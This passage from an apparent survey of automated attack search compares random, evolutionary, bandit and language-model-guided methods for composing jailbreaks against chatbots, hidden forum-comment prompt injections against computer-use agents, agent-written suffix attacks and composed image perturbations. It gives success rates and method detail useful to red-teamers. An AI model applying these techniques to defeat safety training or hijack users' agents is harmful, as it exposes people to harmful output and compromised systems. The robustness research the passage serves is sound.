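The loss in performance also depended on the type of attack. Role-play, prompt injection and other attacks without a cipher considerably reduced Haiku 4.5's performance, but the representative ones that the researchers plotted reduced every stronger model's performance by less than 10%. Ciphers still caused problems for stronger models. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, but a few caused trouble for every model. Attacks that added more text to the prompt generally did more damage (a rank correlation of 0.69), both with and without ciphers. Long stacks of strategies are therefore more likely to degrade the answers, although an attack's length is only a rough measure of its complexity.

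Multiple-choice scores probably understate the damage to weak models, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, losing 39% of its raw score but 64% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The same adjustment barely changes the result for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, which fell from 92.4% to 87.3%.

Answering a multiple-choice question is also easier than carrying out a long task. In a preliminary test, the researchers tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other agents. Nine attacks reduced its scores by 40% on average. For the cipher attacks, the researchers tried to make the agents work in cipher throughout but only partly succeeded. They studied only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless questions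 carry over to harmful ones.

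## Random, evolutionary, bandit and model-guided search

Beam search uses the scores of partial combinations to decide which larger ones to build. Other methods draw whole combinations at random, form new ones from earlier ones, or use a trained model or a language model to choose what to try next. The methods need very different numbers of attempts, so a fair comparison allows each the same number, but few studies do this.

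### Random sampling

The simplest alternative to beam search is Huang's best-of-$n$ attack. For each request, a program draws $n$ random chains from the 20 invertible text transformations, and the attack succeeds if any chain works. It needs a pool of transformations, some rules about their order and a judge. Because no draw depends on an earlier result, all the attempts can run at once, and a misleading early score can't misdirect the search.

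With 25 draws on each of 320 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded on 83.8% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87.5% against Claude 3 Haiku, 91.2% against Claude 3 Opus and 88.1% against both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Success rates were low with one draw per request, so nearly all of the attack's success came from repeated draws.

If a share $q$ of all combinations works on a given request, the chance that at least one of $n$ random draws succeeds is

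$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

Random search needs $n \approx 3/q$ draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one combination that works, where $q$ is the fraction of combinations that work. If one combination in a hundred works, about 300 draws are enough, whether the pool allows a thousand combinations or a billion.

This sets a demanding standard for beam search. The larger of the width-8 beams considered earlier makes 1,160 attempts per turn. If one combination in 390 works on a request, the same number of random draws would have a 95% chance of finding one that works. A beam of that size is therefore worth running against a single request only when working combinations are rarer than that.

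Random sampling is less useful for finding one combination that works on most requests. Best-of-25 shows which requests the target can be made to answer, but it tries each chain only once or twice, which is too few to show which chains are good. A red-teamer who wants to know that has to test every candidate on many requests, which takes as much work per candidate as it does in a beam search.

### Breeding sequences of image attacks

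*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses evolutionary search to combine attacks on image classifiers. Each attack in a sequence starts from the previous attack's output image. If the accumulated change exceeds the overall limit, the program scales it back before the next attack. The pool of attacks also includes one that does nothing, so a three-place sequence can also represent one or two attacks.

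For each position in the sequence, the search chooses an attack, its maximum change to the image and its number of steps. The main experiment used six attacks plus the empty one, with eight values for each setting. This gives $(7 \times 8 \times 8)^3$, or about 90 million, possible sequences of length three.

The researchers searched this space with a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II:

1. Create 20 random sequences and score them.
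2. Choose parents by tournament, which means drawing a few sequences at random and taking the best of them.
3. Cross two parents by cutting both at the same point and swapping the ends. If the parents are a, b, c and d, e, f, a cut after the first place gives a, e, f and d, b, c.
4. Mutate the offspring with small random changes, such as a different attack or a different number of steps.
5. Score 10 offspring, let them compete with the existing sequences for a place in the population, and return to step 2, for up to 40 generations.

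In evolutionary search, crossover can join good halves of two different sequences in a single step. Every candidate is a complete sequence, so its score includes any synergy or interference between its parts. Beam search, by contrast, reaches a strong combination of three strategies only if some smaller part of it scores well enough to be kept.

The algorithm has two objectives: to lower the classifier's robust accuracy and to use few gradient computations. A sequence beats another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. If one sequence is stronger and the other is cheaper, neither beats the other, and the population can keep both. To choose a final winner, the researchers minimised a weighted sum,

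$$\mathcal{L} = -\,(\text{number of images misclassified}) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the number of steps in the $i$-th attack, $N$ is the length of the sequence, and $\alpha$ sets the price of a step.

One study compared four searches on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The Bayesian method fits a statistical model to past trials to predict which attack sequence to try next. The reinforcement learning method trains a small network to propose sequences. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

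| Search | Robust accuracy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Random, best of 100 sequences | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| Genetic algorithm | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

The genetic algorithm found the strongest attack, but it could score up to 20 + 40 × 10 = 420 sequences, while random search scored 100. If the eight hours also refer to one GPU, it ran nine times as long as random search. The experiment supports choosing the genetic algorithm over the two slower methods, but doesn't show how it would compare with random search with equal compute.

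Combining attacks also helped less here than the table suggests. The best single attack in the pool, with tuned settings, reduced robust accuracy to 50.12%, lower than the sequences from random search and reinforcement learning did. Running three attacks separately and keeping whichever succeeded gave 49.58%, and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, gave 49.25%. The winning sequence fooled the classifier on only seven more images in 10,000 than AutoAttack did, but it needed 800 gradient computations, compared with AutoAttack's 4,850.

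### When every single attack fails

Composition had a much larger effect on Bird-or-Bicycle, a contest in which a classifier has to tell photographs of birds from those of bicycles. The attacker may change an image in any way that leaves its subject clear to people. Mao and colleagues used a pool of 19 attacks that the contest had published: 17 corruptions such as fog and blur, an attack that rotates and shifts the image, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs.

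The two leading defences had robust accuracies of nearly 100% against each of these attacks alone. Both accuracies fell to about zero against the sequences of these attacks that the genetic algorithm found.

Beam search could easily fail in such a case because nearly all the single attacks would score zero. It would need a finer score, such as the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

A genetic algorithm can have the same problem if none of its first 20 sequences works, but it at least starts with complete sequences. Random search might also have done well. The researchers fixed the attack settings in this test, leaving only $20^3 = 8{,}000$ sequences of three. All five strong sequences they show apply two simple alterations and then SPSA. One random sequence in 20 ends with SPSA, so 100 draws would include about five. If most such sequences work, random search would have found one,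 but the researchers compared the search methods only on CIFAR-10.

### Searching for an attack on a particular defence

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) searched a wider range of choices. Their tool picks the attacks, their settings and the loss each attack is meant to raise. It can also modify a copy of the network to make it easier to attack, for instance by removing a layer that hides useful gradients. It then uses the copy to find altered images and tests them on the original network.

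This tool also builds sequences, but each attack runs on the original image, and only if the earlier attacks have failed. The sequence succeeds if any of its attacks does, so its success rate is the union coverage of those attacks. The tool builds the sequence greedily, choosing at each step the attack that breaks the most images not yet broken.

Greedy search suits this problem well. Adding an attack to such a list never loses a success, and the number of new successes it brings never increases as the list grows. A greedy list of three attacks therefore breaks at least $1 - (2/3)^3 \approx 70\%$ as many images as the best possible list of three, provided that each step finds the best attack to add. Because of interference and synergy, composed attacks have neither property, so this guarantee does not apply to greedy or beam search over combinations.

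The tool saves time by dropping weak candidates early. For each place in the list, it tries 64 configurations on 100 images, using a statistical model of earlier results to choose the settings. It then tests the best 16 configurations on 200 images and the best four on 400, and keeps one. This takes at most

$$64 \times 100 + 16 \times 200 + 4 \times 400 = 11{,}200$$

attacks on individual images, compared with 25,600 for testing all 64 configurations on 400. A beam search could use the same schedule within each step.

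Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. On ten of them, the tool broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong and typically twice as fast.

The gains were large on defences with unusual parts, such as detectors that reject suspicious images. One detector missed a relatively weak attack but caught stronger ones, because they made the classifier unusually confident. On five leading models whose developers had mainly refined adversarial training, robust accuracy differed from AutoAttack's figure by less than 0.1 points.

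Some of the largest gains took more computing time. On one defence, the tool lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the normal time limit and by 47 points with a much longer one. The longer attack took 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack.

### A bandit that chooses examples

In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between testing the machines and playing the one that seems best. The h4rm3l search by Doumbouya and colleagues treats earlier attacks as the machines. Playing one means showing it to a language model as an example for writing new attacks.

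In each round, the language model reads 15 example programs and writes 20 new ones. The system tests each valid program on five requests and adds those that beat the pool's average success rate to the examples. To decide how likely an example with success rate $s$ is to be used in round $t$, it draws a random number

$$P \sim \text{Beta}(\lambda t s,\; \lambda t (1-s)).$$

This distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Its mean is $s$, and its variance is $s(1-s)/(\lambda t + 1)$, which falls each round. For an attack with a 40% success rate, the standard deviation is 0.15 when $\lambda t = 10$ and 0.05 when $\lambda t = 100$. Weaker attacks are therefore often selected in early rounds, while selection in later rounds follows the scores more closely. A larger $\lambda$ makes this happen sooner.

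A statistical weakness of the rule is that the variance shrinks over time even if nobody tests the attack again. If an attack succeeded on two of five requests in the first round and is never retested, the formula treats its score as far more certain by round 50, though the score still rests on only five results. An attack that succeeded on all five has a variance of zero from the start, even if it succeeded by luck.

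The researchers also tried a rule that reduces the variance only as evidence arrives. It judges an example by the success rates $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of the new attacks written while it was on display:

$$P \sim \text{Beta}\Big(1 + \sum_i s_i,\; 1 + \sum_i (1 - s_i)\Big).$$

Against GPT-4o, both rules did better than choosing examples uniformly at random, and the simpler rule did best. After ten rounds, which used at most 1,000 responses from GPT-4o, the simpler rule's top 20 attacks scored above 80% on average. The uniform method is a fairly strong baseline because it also kept only attacks that beat the average.

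The choice of building blocks also mattered. In one version, the language model could use only two general blocks, one that adds text around the request and one that runs any Python function. These two can express every attack in the language, but after 80 rounds the top 20 still averaged less than 70%. Named, ready-made strategies evidently gave the model a better idea of what to try.

Scores from the search were often too high, as expected when each attack is tested on only five requests. Against Llama 3 8B, the top 20 attacks eventually averaged more than 80% during the search. When the researchers retested the ten highest-scoring attacks on 50 requests, the best reached 74%. The best score against Claude 3 Sonnet fell even further, to 44%, but Anthropic had added safety filters to the researchers' account in the meantime. After retesting, the best attack on each of the six models still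 beat the best existing attack by 10 to 50 points.

Attacks that succeeded on one model rarely worked as well on the others. Attacks transferred to some extent between the two Anthropic models and between the two OpenAI models, but the best attacks on Llama 3 70B did not work well on Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were exceptions, because attacks developed against any of the six models worked well on both.

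### A bandit over millions of combinations

h4rm3l scores each example separately, which is impractical when the pool is so large that the search will never try most combinations. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a small neural network to predict the success of untested combinations from the results of similar ones.

They took 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 strategies from the WildTeaming collection. One request and one strategy can be paired in about 672 million ways, and adding a second strategy gives more than 8 trillion. The system converts each text into ten numbers that represent its meaning and joins the numbers for the request and its strategies. Each trial then has five steps:

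1. Draw 500 candidate combinations at random.
2. Have the network predict how likely each one is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Draw a random score for each candidate from its prediction, and pick the highest.
4. Have the attacker model write a prompt from the chosen request and strategies, send it to the target and judge the response.
5. Update the network with the result. If the attack succeeded, block that exact combination from further use.

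This method is called neural Thompson sampling. The random score $\hat r$ for a combination $x$ comes from a normal distribution:

$$\hat r(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x),\, \sigma^2(x)\big), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \lambda\, g(x)^{\top} U^{-1} g(x).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the network's prediction, and $g(x)$ is the gradient of that prediction with respect to the network's weights. The matrix $U$ accumulates the gradients of combinations that the system has already tried. The variance is therefore larger for combinations unlike the earlier ones, which makes them more likely to draw a high score by chance. A larger $\lambda$ makes the system explore more and concentrate less on what has worked.

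Every method got 10,000 trials, so this is one of the few fair comparisons with random choice. The table shows the share of trials that succeeded, with one strategy per prompt.

| Target | Random choice | Bandit, large $\lambda$ | Bandit, small $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Learning clearly helped, but the bandit could choose the requests as well as the strategies, and much of its improvement seems to have come from choosing requests that the target was less likely to refuse. With a small $\lambda$, its successful requests became more alike, while its strategies stayed almost as varied as random ones. The researchers suggest that these targets have defences against certain kinds of request but not against particular kinds of strategy. A search limited to a fixed set of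 requests couldn't gain as much this way.

A separate test used three strategies per prompt. Random choice did no better with three strategies than with one, succeeding 25.0% of the time compared with 25.2% on Mistral 7B, and 17.7% compared with 18.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. This supports the earlier conclusion that unselected combinations are no stronger on average than single strategies. The bandit still roughly doubled the random rate, but its success rate on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55.8% with one strategy to 37.1% with three. Each extra strategy adds ten inputs to the network, while the number of trials it learns from stays the same.

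After training the bandit on the WildTeaming data, Zymet and colleagues also tested it on fixed requests from HarmBench. With up to 150 attempts per request, it succeeded on 100% of requests against Mistral 7B and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. AutoDAN-Turbo had reached 97.6% and 67.2%, respectively, and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) 62.5% and 24.4%.

These results provide little evidence about whether the bandit had learned which strategies to use. If every request were equally hard and attempts were independent, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would produce 93.4% success within 150 attempts. Choosing strategies at random might do as well, but the researchers didn't include that in this test. They took the figures for competing methods from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper. AutoDAN-Turbo stopped when its own scorer gave a high enough score, whereas the bandit kept trying until the HarmBench classifier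 counted a response as a success. The same classifier decided the final result, so the bandit had up to 150 chances to benefit from a false positive.

A bandit trained on one model still worked on another without further training. With a small $\lambda$, a bandit trained on Mistral 7B succeeded in 25.4% of trials on Llama 3 70B, compared with 8.8% for random choice and 45.0% for a bandit trained on Llama 3 70B. It transferred better than h4rm3l, possibly because it carries over general preferences, including which requests are easier, rather than exact attack programs.

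### Language models that choose the next strategy

A language model can replace the trained predictor, because it has already learned something about strategies and can use the target's responses. TAP (Mehrotra et al., 2023) is the closest of these methods to beam search. An attacker model writes several revisions of each kept prompt, based on the target's earlier responses. An evaluator model discards the revisions that are off topic. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

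This is a beam search over prompts instead of lists of strategies. The attacker model can use any strategy it can generate, not just those in a pool, but nothing makes it try different combinations systematically. The search also produces a prompt for one particular request, without an explicit list of strategies to reuse on the next request.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of four human-developed attacks, and an agent adds eight more after reading research papers and testing its own code. For each request, a language model picks an attack from the list, applies it, checks the result and picks another to apply on top. The system records how often each attack and each combination has worked, the resources they used and which ones succeeded on similar requests.

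A beam search tests every possible extension of the combinations it keeps. AutoRedTeamer uses a language model to pick the extension that looks best and tests only that one. It works like a greedy search with very few attempts, and it depends on the model picking well.

Zhou and colleagues tested both the guesses and the memory on GPT-4o:

| Method of choosing attacks | Success rate | Model calls per request |
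|---|---|---|
| Language model with memory | 69% | 16 |
| Language model without memory | 43% | 24 |
| Random | 12% | 20 |

The budgets are similar, so the comparison is good evidence that informed choice helped. But random choice did surprisingly badly, since a single expert-written prompt from the same library succeeded on 37% of requests, three times as many. Adding random attacks seems to have spoiled some that would have worked alone. Random choice did far better in the multimodal study against GPT-5, so the result depends heavily on the pool and on how well its attacks combine.

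The researchers also compared AutoRedTeamer with TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo on 240 HarmBench requests.

| Target | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 76% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 2% | 28% |

TAP made between 632 and 762 model calls per request, while AutoRedTeamer made between 9 and 16, plus 82 to prepare its library. AutoDAN-Turbo needed few calls per request on three of the targets but about 60,000 to build its library. AutoRedTeamer needed few calls in large part because it started with attacks that people had already made strong. The expert-written prompt alone succeeded on 63% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B, a higher rate than TAP's.

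The researchers then retested the best combinations from the system's memory on HarmBench, because the scores in memory came from only some of the requests. The best pair succeeded 83% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 63% for its stronger part alone and between 32% and 40% for its weaker part. If the two attacks worked independently and were tried in separate prompts, at least one would succeed on 75% to 78% of requests. Combining them therefore probably has some benefit over trying them separately, although nobody measured how many requests the separate attacks would cover between them.

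### Learning new strategies from failed attacks

All of these searches do best when the pool already contains strategies that work on the target. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a search that adds strategies to its own pool. It builds on their earlier CoP method, in which an attacker model combines several written principles into one prompt.

The targets are computer-use agents, which view the screen and operate a computer with the mouse, keyboard and terminal. The attack is an indirect prompt injection hidden in a forum comment that the agent reads while doing a task for its user. It succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's command and also finishes the user's task. A program checks both by inspecting the machine's files, services and permissions, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model that an attack could fool.

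The search starts with 11 principles written by people. For each task, the attacker model usually picks two to four and writes an injection that combines them. If the attack fails, the system prompts a language model to examine what the agent did, identify what seems to have stopped the attack and write a new principle for getting around it. The system removes near-duplicates and adds the new principle to a library shared by all tasks. It makes up to ten attempts per task.

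| Target | Fixed injection | Original principles | With learned principles | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% | 14% |

The comparison of the original and learned principles is the better controlled one, because both versions had ten attempts. The learned principles raised success by 14 to 20 percentage points, or only seven to ten of the 50 tasks in each case.

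The gain from combining the original principles is less certain because the combinations had ten attempts and the fixed injection had only one. Some repeated attempts with the fixed injection might have succeeded, since the agent's behaviour can vary between runs, though Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating a fixed text would only reproduce the same injection. They also didn't test single principles or random combinations, or match the number of calls to helper models across methods.

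Two principles learned from Claude Opus 4.6 also helped against the other agents. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, adding one raised attack success from 8% to 18%, and the other raised it from 8% to 12%. On Claude Opus 4.8, success rose from 10% to 16% and 14%. In a separate test on 50 new tasks, the full learned library raised success by 8 to 20 points without further learning. A written principle may transfer more easily than a finished attack because the attacker model can adapt it to each new case.

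This search needs more feedback than most black-box attacks do. During learning, the attacker sees the agent's screens and actions, any reasoning it reports, and whether the attack worked. An attacker who plants a comment on a public forum would normally see none of this, but could practise on their own agent first.

### Agents that write the attack algorithm

*Claudini* (2026) describes a search for better attack algorithms instead of better prompts. A coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of more than 30 published methods for tuning a suffix with gradients, most of them descended from GCG. It writes a new variant, tests it with a fixed amount of compute, studies the result and tries again. It keeps every variant so that later ones can build on it.

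One run targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether messages break a safety policy. The best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. An independent second run reached 75%. The 80% and 75% figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best method in each run by its success on the same held-out requests. The best published method was chosen the same way, but from fewer candidates.

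Another run developed attack methods on unrelated models, where the goal was to make the models produce random strings of tokens. The best of these methods succeeded on all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the model trained to withstand prompt injections, compared with 82% for the best tuned version of an existing method.

The researchers compared the agent with Optuna, a program that uses Bayesian optimisation to tune settings. Optuna had 100 trials for each of 25 existing methods, or 2,500 in all. The agent had 100 trials, beat Optuna's best result by its sixth, and finished with a loss about ten times lower. Optuna could change only the settings within a method, whereas the agent could combine parts of several methods.

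Most of the agent's progress came from combining and tuning known methods. New ideas were rare and mostly concerned ways to get the search unstuck. As in h4rm3l, the search was much more effective with a good set of existing components. With all the published methods, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on one model, but starting with GCG alone it reached only 2.12, even with internet access.

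*Claudini* needs access to the target's weights, or to a similar model to develop the algorithm on. It also tests each idea by running a complete attack, which the researchers think makes it harder for the agent to explore unfinished ideas.

### When a beam is the better choice

Beam search works best when the scores of partial combinations are informative. Suppose a red-teamer wants the best pair from a pool of strategies and uses a beam of width 5. The search tests each strategy on its own, then every pair that contains at least one of the five best. The table compares this search with testing the same number of random pairs, assuming exact scores and no repeats.

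| | Pool of 12 | Pool of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that the beam tests | 57 | 285 |
| Chance that random pairs include the best one | 86% | 23% |
| Chance that the beam does, if single scores are uninformative | 68% | 19% |
| Chance that the beam does, if one of the five best strategies is always in the best pair | 100% | 100% |

Beam search always finds the best pair when the strategies' individual scores are informative, and its advantage over random sampling is larger with the larger pool. If the scores are uninformative, it does worse than random sampling because it wastes attempts testing strategies individually. Misleading scores do less harm with a small pool, because the beam still tests most pairs. With 12 strategies there are only 66 pairs, so the red-teamer could test them all. Beam search is more useful for combinations of three or four strategies, when even a small pool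 gives too many to test.

Beam search becomes impractical when the pool is very large. With the 13,311 strategies from WildTeaming, one step of a width-8 beam would take more than 106,000 attempts, over ten times the entire budget of the bandit by Zymet and colleagues. A bandit can skip most of the pool because its network generalises between similar strategies. A red-teamer would have to reduce the pool before using a beam, for example by retrieval, as Liu and Xiao do.

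Beam search also needs queries that are quick to run. For a pool of 12 strategies, testing 57 combinations on 50 requests takes 2,850 responses, or less than an hour at one per second. With computer-use agents, each attempt runs a whole task on a virtual machine, and Xiong and colleagues allowed only ten attempts per task. Even a width-2 beam over their 11 principles would need about 30 attempts to finish testing pairs. With so few attempts, it makes more sense to let a language model choose combinations or to draw them at random.

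In the word-swap attacks that Yoo and colleagues compared, greedy search did nearly as well as a wider beam, even though queries took little compute and the classifier's confidence gave a detailed score after every swap. A wider beam is worthwhile when strategies interact so strongly that greedy search misses the best combination, but the parts of that combination still score well enough to stay in the beam.

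## Training image classifiers on composed attacks

Searching over combinations finds stronger attacks, but they aren't necessarily better training data than random ones. Image classifiers are a good place to test whether they are, because every image has a known label, so scoring an attack doesn't require a judge. An attacker with the network's weights can also use gradients to tune each part of a combination.

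Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues presented generalised adversarial training in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022; published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023). The method keeps the usual min-max objective but lets the inner attacker apply several changes to the same image. They trained one network on combinations of changes in random order and another on combinations in an order the attack had learned.

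### Six changes with adjustable strength

The attack combines six changes:

| Change | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Hue | any turn of the colour wheel |
| Saturation | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Contrast | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | up or down by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Rotation | up to 10° either way |
| Pixel noise | up to 8/255 per pixel (4/255 on ImageNet) |

Hsiung and colleagues call the first five semantic changes. A person may notice them but can still recognise the subject. Each has a single strength, $\delta_k$, which starts at a random value and then moves in small steps that increase the network's loss $L$:

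$$\delta_k \leftarrow \text{clip}\!\left(\delta_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_k}\right).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and clipping keeps the strength within its range. When the attack takes ten steps, $\alpha$ for rotation is 2.5°, so eight steps are enough to cross the full range.

The attack tunes the strength of each change in turn, working on the image that the previous change produced. The researchers also tried tuning all the strengths at once, but this made the attack weaker. The network trained on random orders misclassified 77.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly when the strengths were tuned one at a time, compared with 56.2% when they were tuned together. The researchers suggest that joint tuning is harder because it has to adjust more variables at once.

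### How the attack learns an order

Six changes can be applied in 6! = 720 orders. At ten steps per change, trying every order would take 43,200 gradient steps per image. The attack instead learns an order using a table of weights $Z$, with a row for each position and a column for each change. Each row and column sums to 1.

If the table contained only zeros and ones, it would be a permutation matrix, which describes exactly one order. Allowing fractions (a relaxed permutation matrix) lets the attack improve the order gradually with gradients. Each update has five steps:

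1. Build a surrogate image. At each position, apply all six changes separately to the current image and average the results, using that position's weights. With weights of 0.7 for hue and 0.3 for rotation, the result looks like a double exposure, 70% recoloured image and 30% rotated image. It then goes on to the next position.
2. Compute the network's loss on the finished surrogate, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
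3. Add the gradient to the weights and take the exponential of every entry, which makes them all positive.
4. Divide each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeat for 20 rounds. This procedure, called Sinkhorn normalisation, brings all the sums close to 1 again.
5. Give each change its own position so that the total weight is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best choice.

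An invented example with three changes shows why the last step needs an assignment algorithm:

| Position | Hue | Rotation | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The best assignment is hue first, rotation second and pixel noise third, with a total weight of 1.40. Taking the largest weight in each row would put hue both first and second.

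No real attack produces the blended surrogate, so an order that looks good on it may not be the strongest. Learned orders still worked better than random ones. In testing, both versions of the attack could try up to five orders per image, stopping when one succeeded. For the network trained only on pixel noise, robust accuracy was 10.8% under random orders and 3.7% under learned orders.

### Random and learned orders as training data

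Training on all six changes from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started with networks already adversarially trained on pixel noise and trained them further on composed attacks. The table shows the results for ResNet50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Both attack columns use learned orders.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Five semantic changes | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
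| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| Pixel noise only | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Composed, random orders | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| Composed, learned orders | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Training on random orders raised robust accuracy under all six changes by 15.1 percentage points, and learning the order added another 3.0. So about five sixths of the gain required no search over orders. Under the five semantic changes, random and learned orders gave almost equal robust accuracy.

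Learning the order also raised the training time on eight GPUs from about 16 hours to 28. Both versions trained for up to 150 passes through the data, so the random version trained for about 12 fewer hours. The random version might have closed some of the gap with more training or a larger network.

Learned orders had a similar advantage on other networks and data. On WideResNet-34, a wider network, robust accuracy under all six changes was 20.1% with random orders and 21.9% with learned ones. Under the semantic changes, however, random orders were slightly better (67.8% against 66.7%). On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, robust accuracy under all six changes was 26.8% with random orders and 28.2% with learned ones. The researchers seem to have trained each network once, so random variation in training could explain part of these small differences.

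Searching made much more difference in testing than in training. Switching the test from random to learned orders lowered the robust accuracy of the network trained on random orders from 30.0% to 18.8%. A developer who trains on random combinations may therefore still need a search to measure how robust the network is.

The training benefit may be small partly because all 2,048 images in a training batch shared one order. The order that raises the average loss over the batch can be far from the worst order for many individual images.

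### What learned orders added

Learned orders helped mainly when the attack included pixel noise. In three tests that combined pixel noise with two semantic changes, learned orders raised ResNet50's robust accuracy by 3.3 to 3.6 points. Against pixel noise alone, they raised it from 42.7% to 46.6%. The network trained only on pixel noise reached 53.5%, so both versions trained on composed attacks had lost some of their original robustness.

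This may be because learned orders put the pixel noise last more often than random orders, which do so one time in six. In experiments on ImageNet with two changes at a time, attacks on the pixel-noise network succeeded 3.3 to 9.4 points more often when the noise came after the semantic change. Noise that comes first is tuned for an image that the next change alters. If learned orders do put the noise last more often, they train the network more often against noise at full strength. Always putting the noise last might then give much of the same benefit without the extra 12 hours, but Hsiung and colleagues trained only with random and learned orders.

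They also tried a much simpler kind of training data. Before training, they applied semantic changes to the CIFAR-10 images in random orders and at random strengths, then ran ordinary adversarial training on the altered images. The table compares this method with the others on WideResNet-34. The tests again used learned orders.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Five semantic changes | All six changes |
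|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise only | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Random changes made in advance | 85.4% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
| Tuned strengths, random orders | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| Tuned strengths, learned orders | 83.2% | 66.7% | 21.9% |

Random changes alone account for 8.3 of the 20.4 points gained under all six changes. The next 10.3 points came with the switch to strengths tuned against the current network. Tuning is also a kind of search, so the experiment shows only that searching over orders added little once the strengths were tuned, not that searching is useless for training.

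However, tuning may not account for all of the 10.3 points. The network trained on ready-made changes seems to have been trained with a different loss, TRADES, which rewards similar outputs on clean and attacked images. When the researchers used TRADES with tuned strengths and random orders, robust accuracy under all six changes was only 5.0%. The choice of loss could therefore matter much more than the order.

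The pixel-noise network had never trained on rotated or recoloured images, so some of the gain credited to composition may come simply from seeing these changes. Hsiung and colleagues also didn't include a network trained on the same six changes, one per image, which would have separated the two effects.

### Adding changes one at a time

On ImageNet, the researchers trained only with random orders, which still took about three days on 64 GPUs. They then attacked the network with a growing list of changes.

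| Changes in the attack | Pixel-noise training | Composed training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| + saturation | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| + rotation, brightness | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| + contrast | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| + pixel noise | 2.8% | 11.8% |

For the network with composed training, adding four semantic changes to hue lowered robust accuracy by 12.1 points, and then adding pixel noise lowered it by another 27.1. Robust accuracy against pixel noise alone was 25.2%. If the noise and the semantic changes acted independently, the network would classify about 38.9% × 25.2% / 60.0% = 16.3% of images correctly under both. It classified only 11.8% correctly, so the combination was stronger than independent effects would predict.

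In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) studied how well small combinations predict larger ones, which also matters for a beam search that builds combinations step by step. They used three changes at five strengths each, measured the 91 settings with at most two changes, and trained a statistical model to predict the other 125. Across four image tasks and one text task, the model's average error over groups of settings was usually small, and it was at most 10.9 points in the hardest group, where all three changes were strong.

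That result is encouraging for beam search, but the strengths were fixed in advance rather than tuned against the network. An attacker looks for the unusual combinations that break a network, and a model that predicts averages well can still miss them.

### Rankings under composed attacks

Developers need to test for both pixel noise and composed attacks, because networks that resist the first don't necessarily resist the second. Hsiung and colleagues took the ten leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and ranked them under AutoAttack, which uses pixel noise, and under composed attacks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.36 when the composed attacks were applied in random order and 0.38 when the order was learned, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

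For $n$ networks whose ranks in two tests differ by $d_i$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With ten networks, a value of 0.36 means that a typical network moves about three places between the rankings. If the rankings were unrelated, it would move about four.

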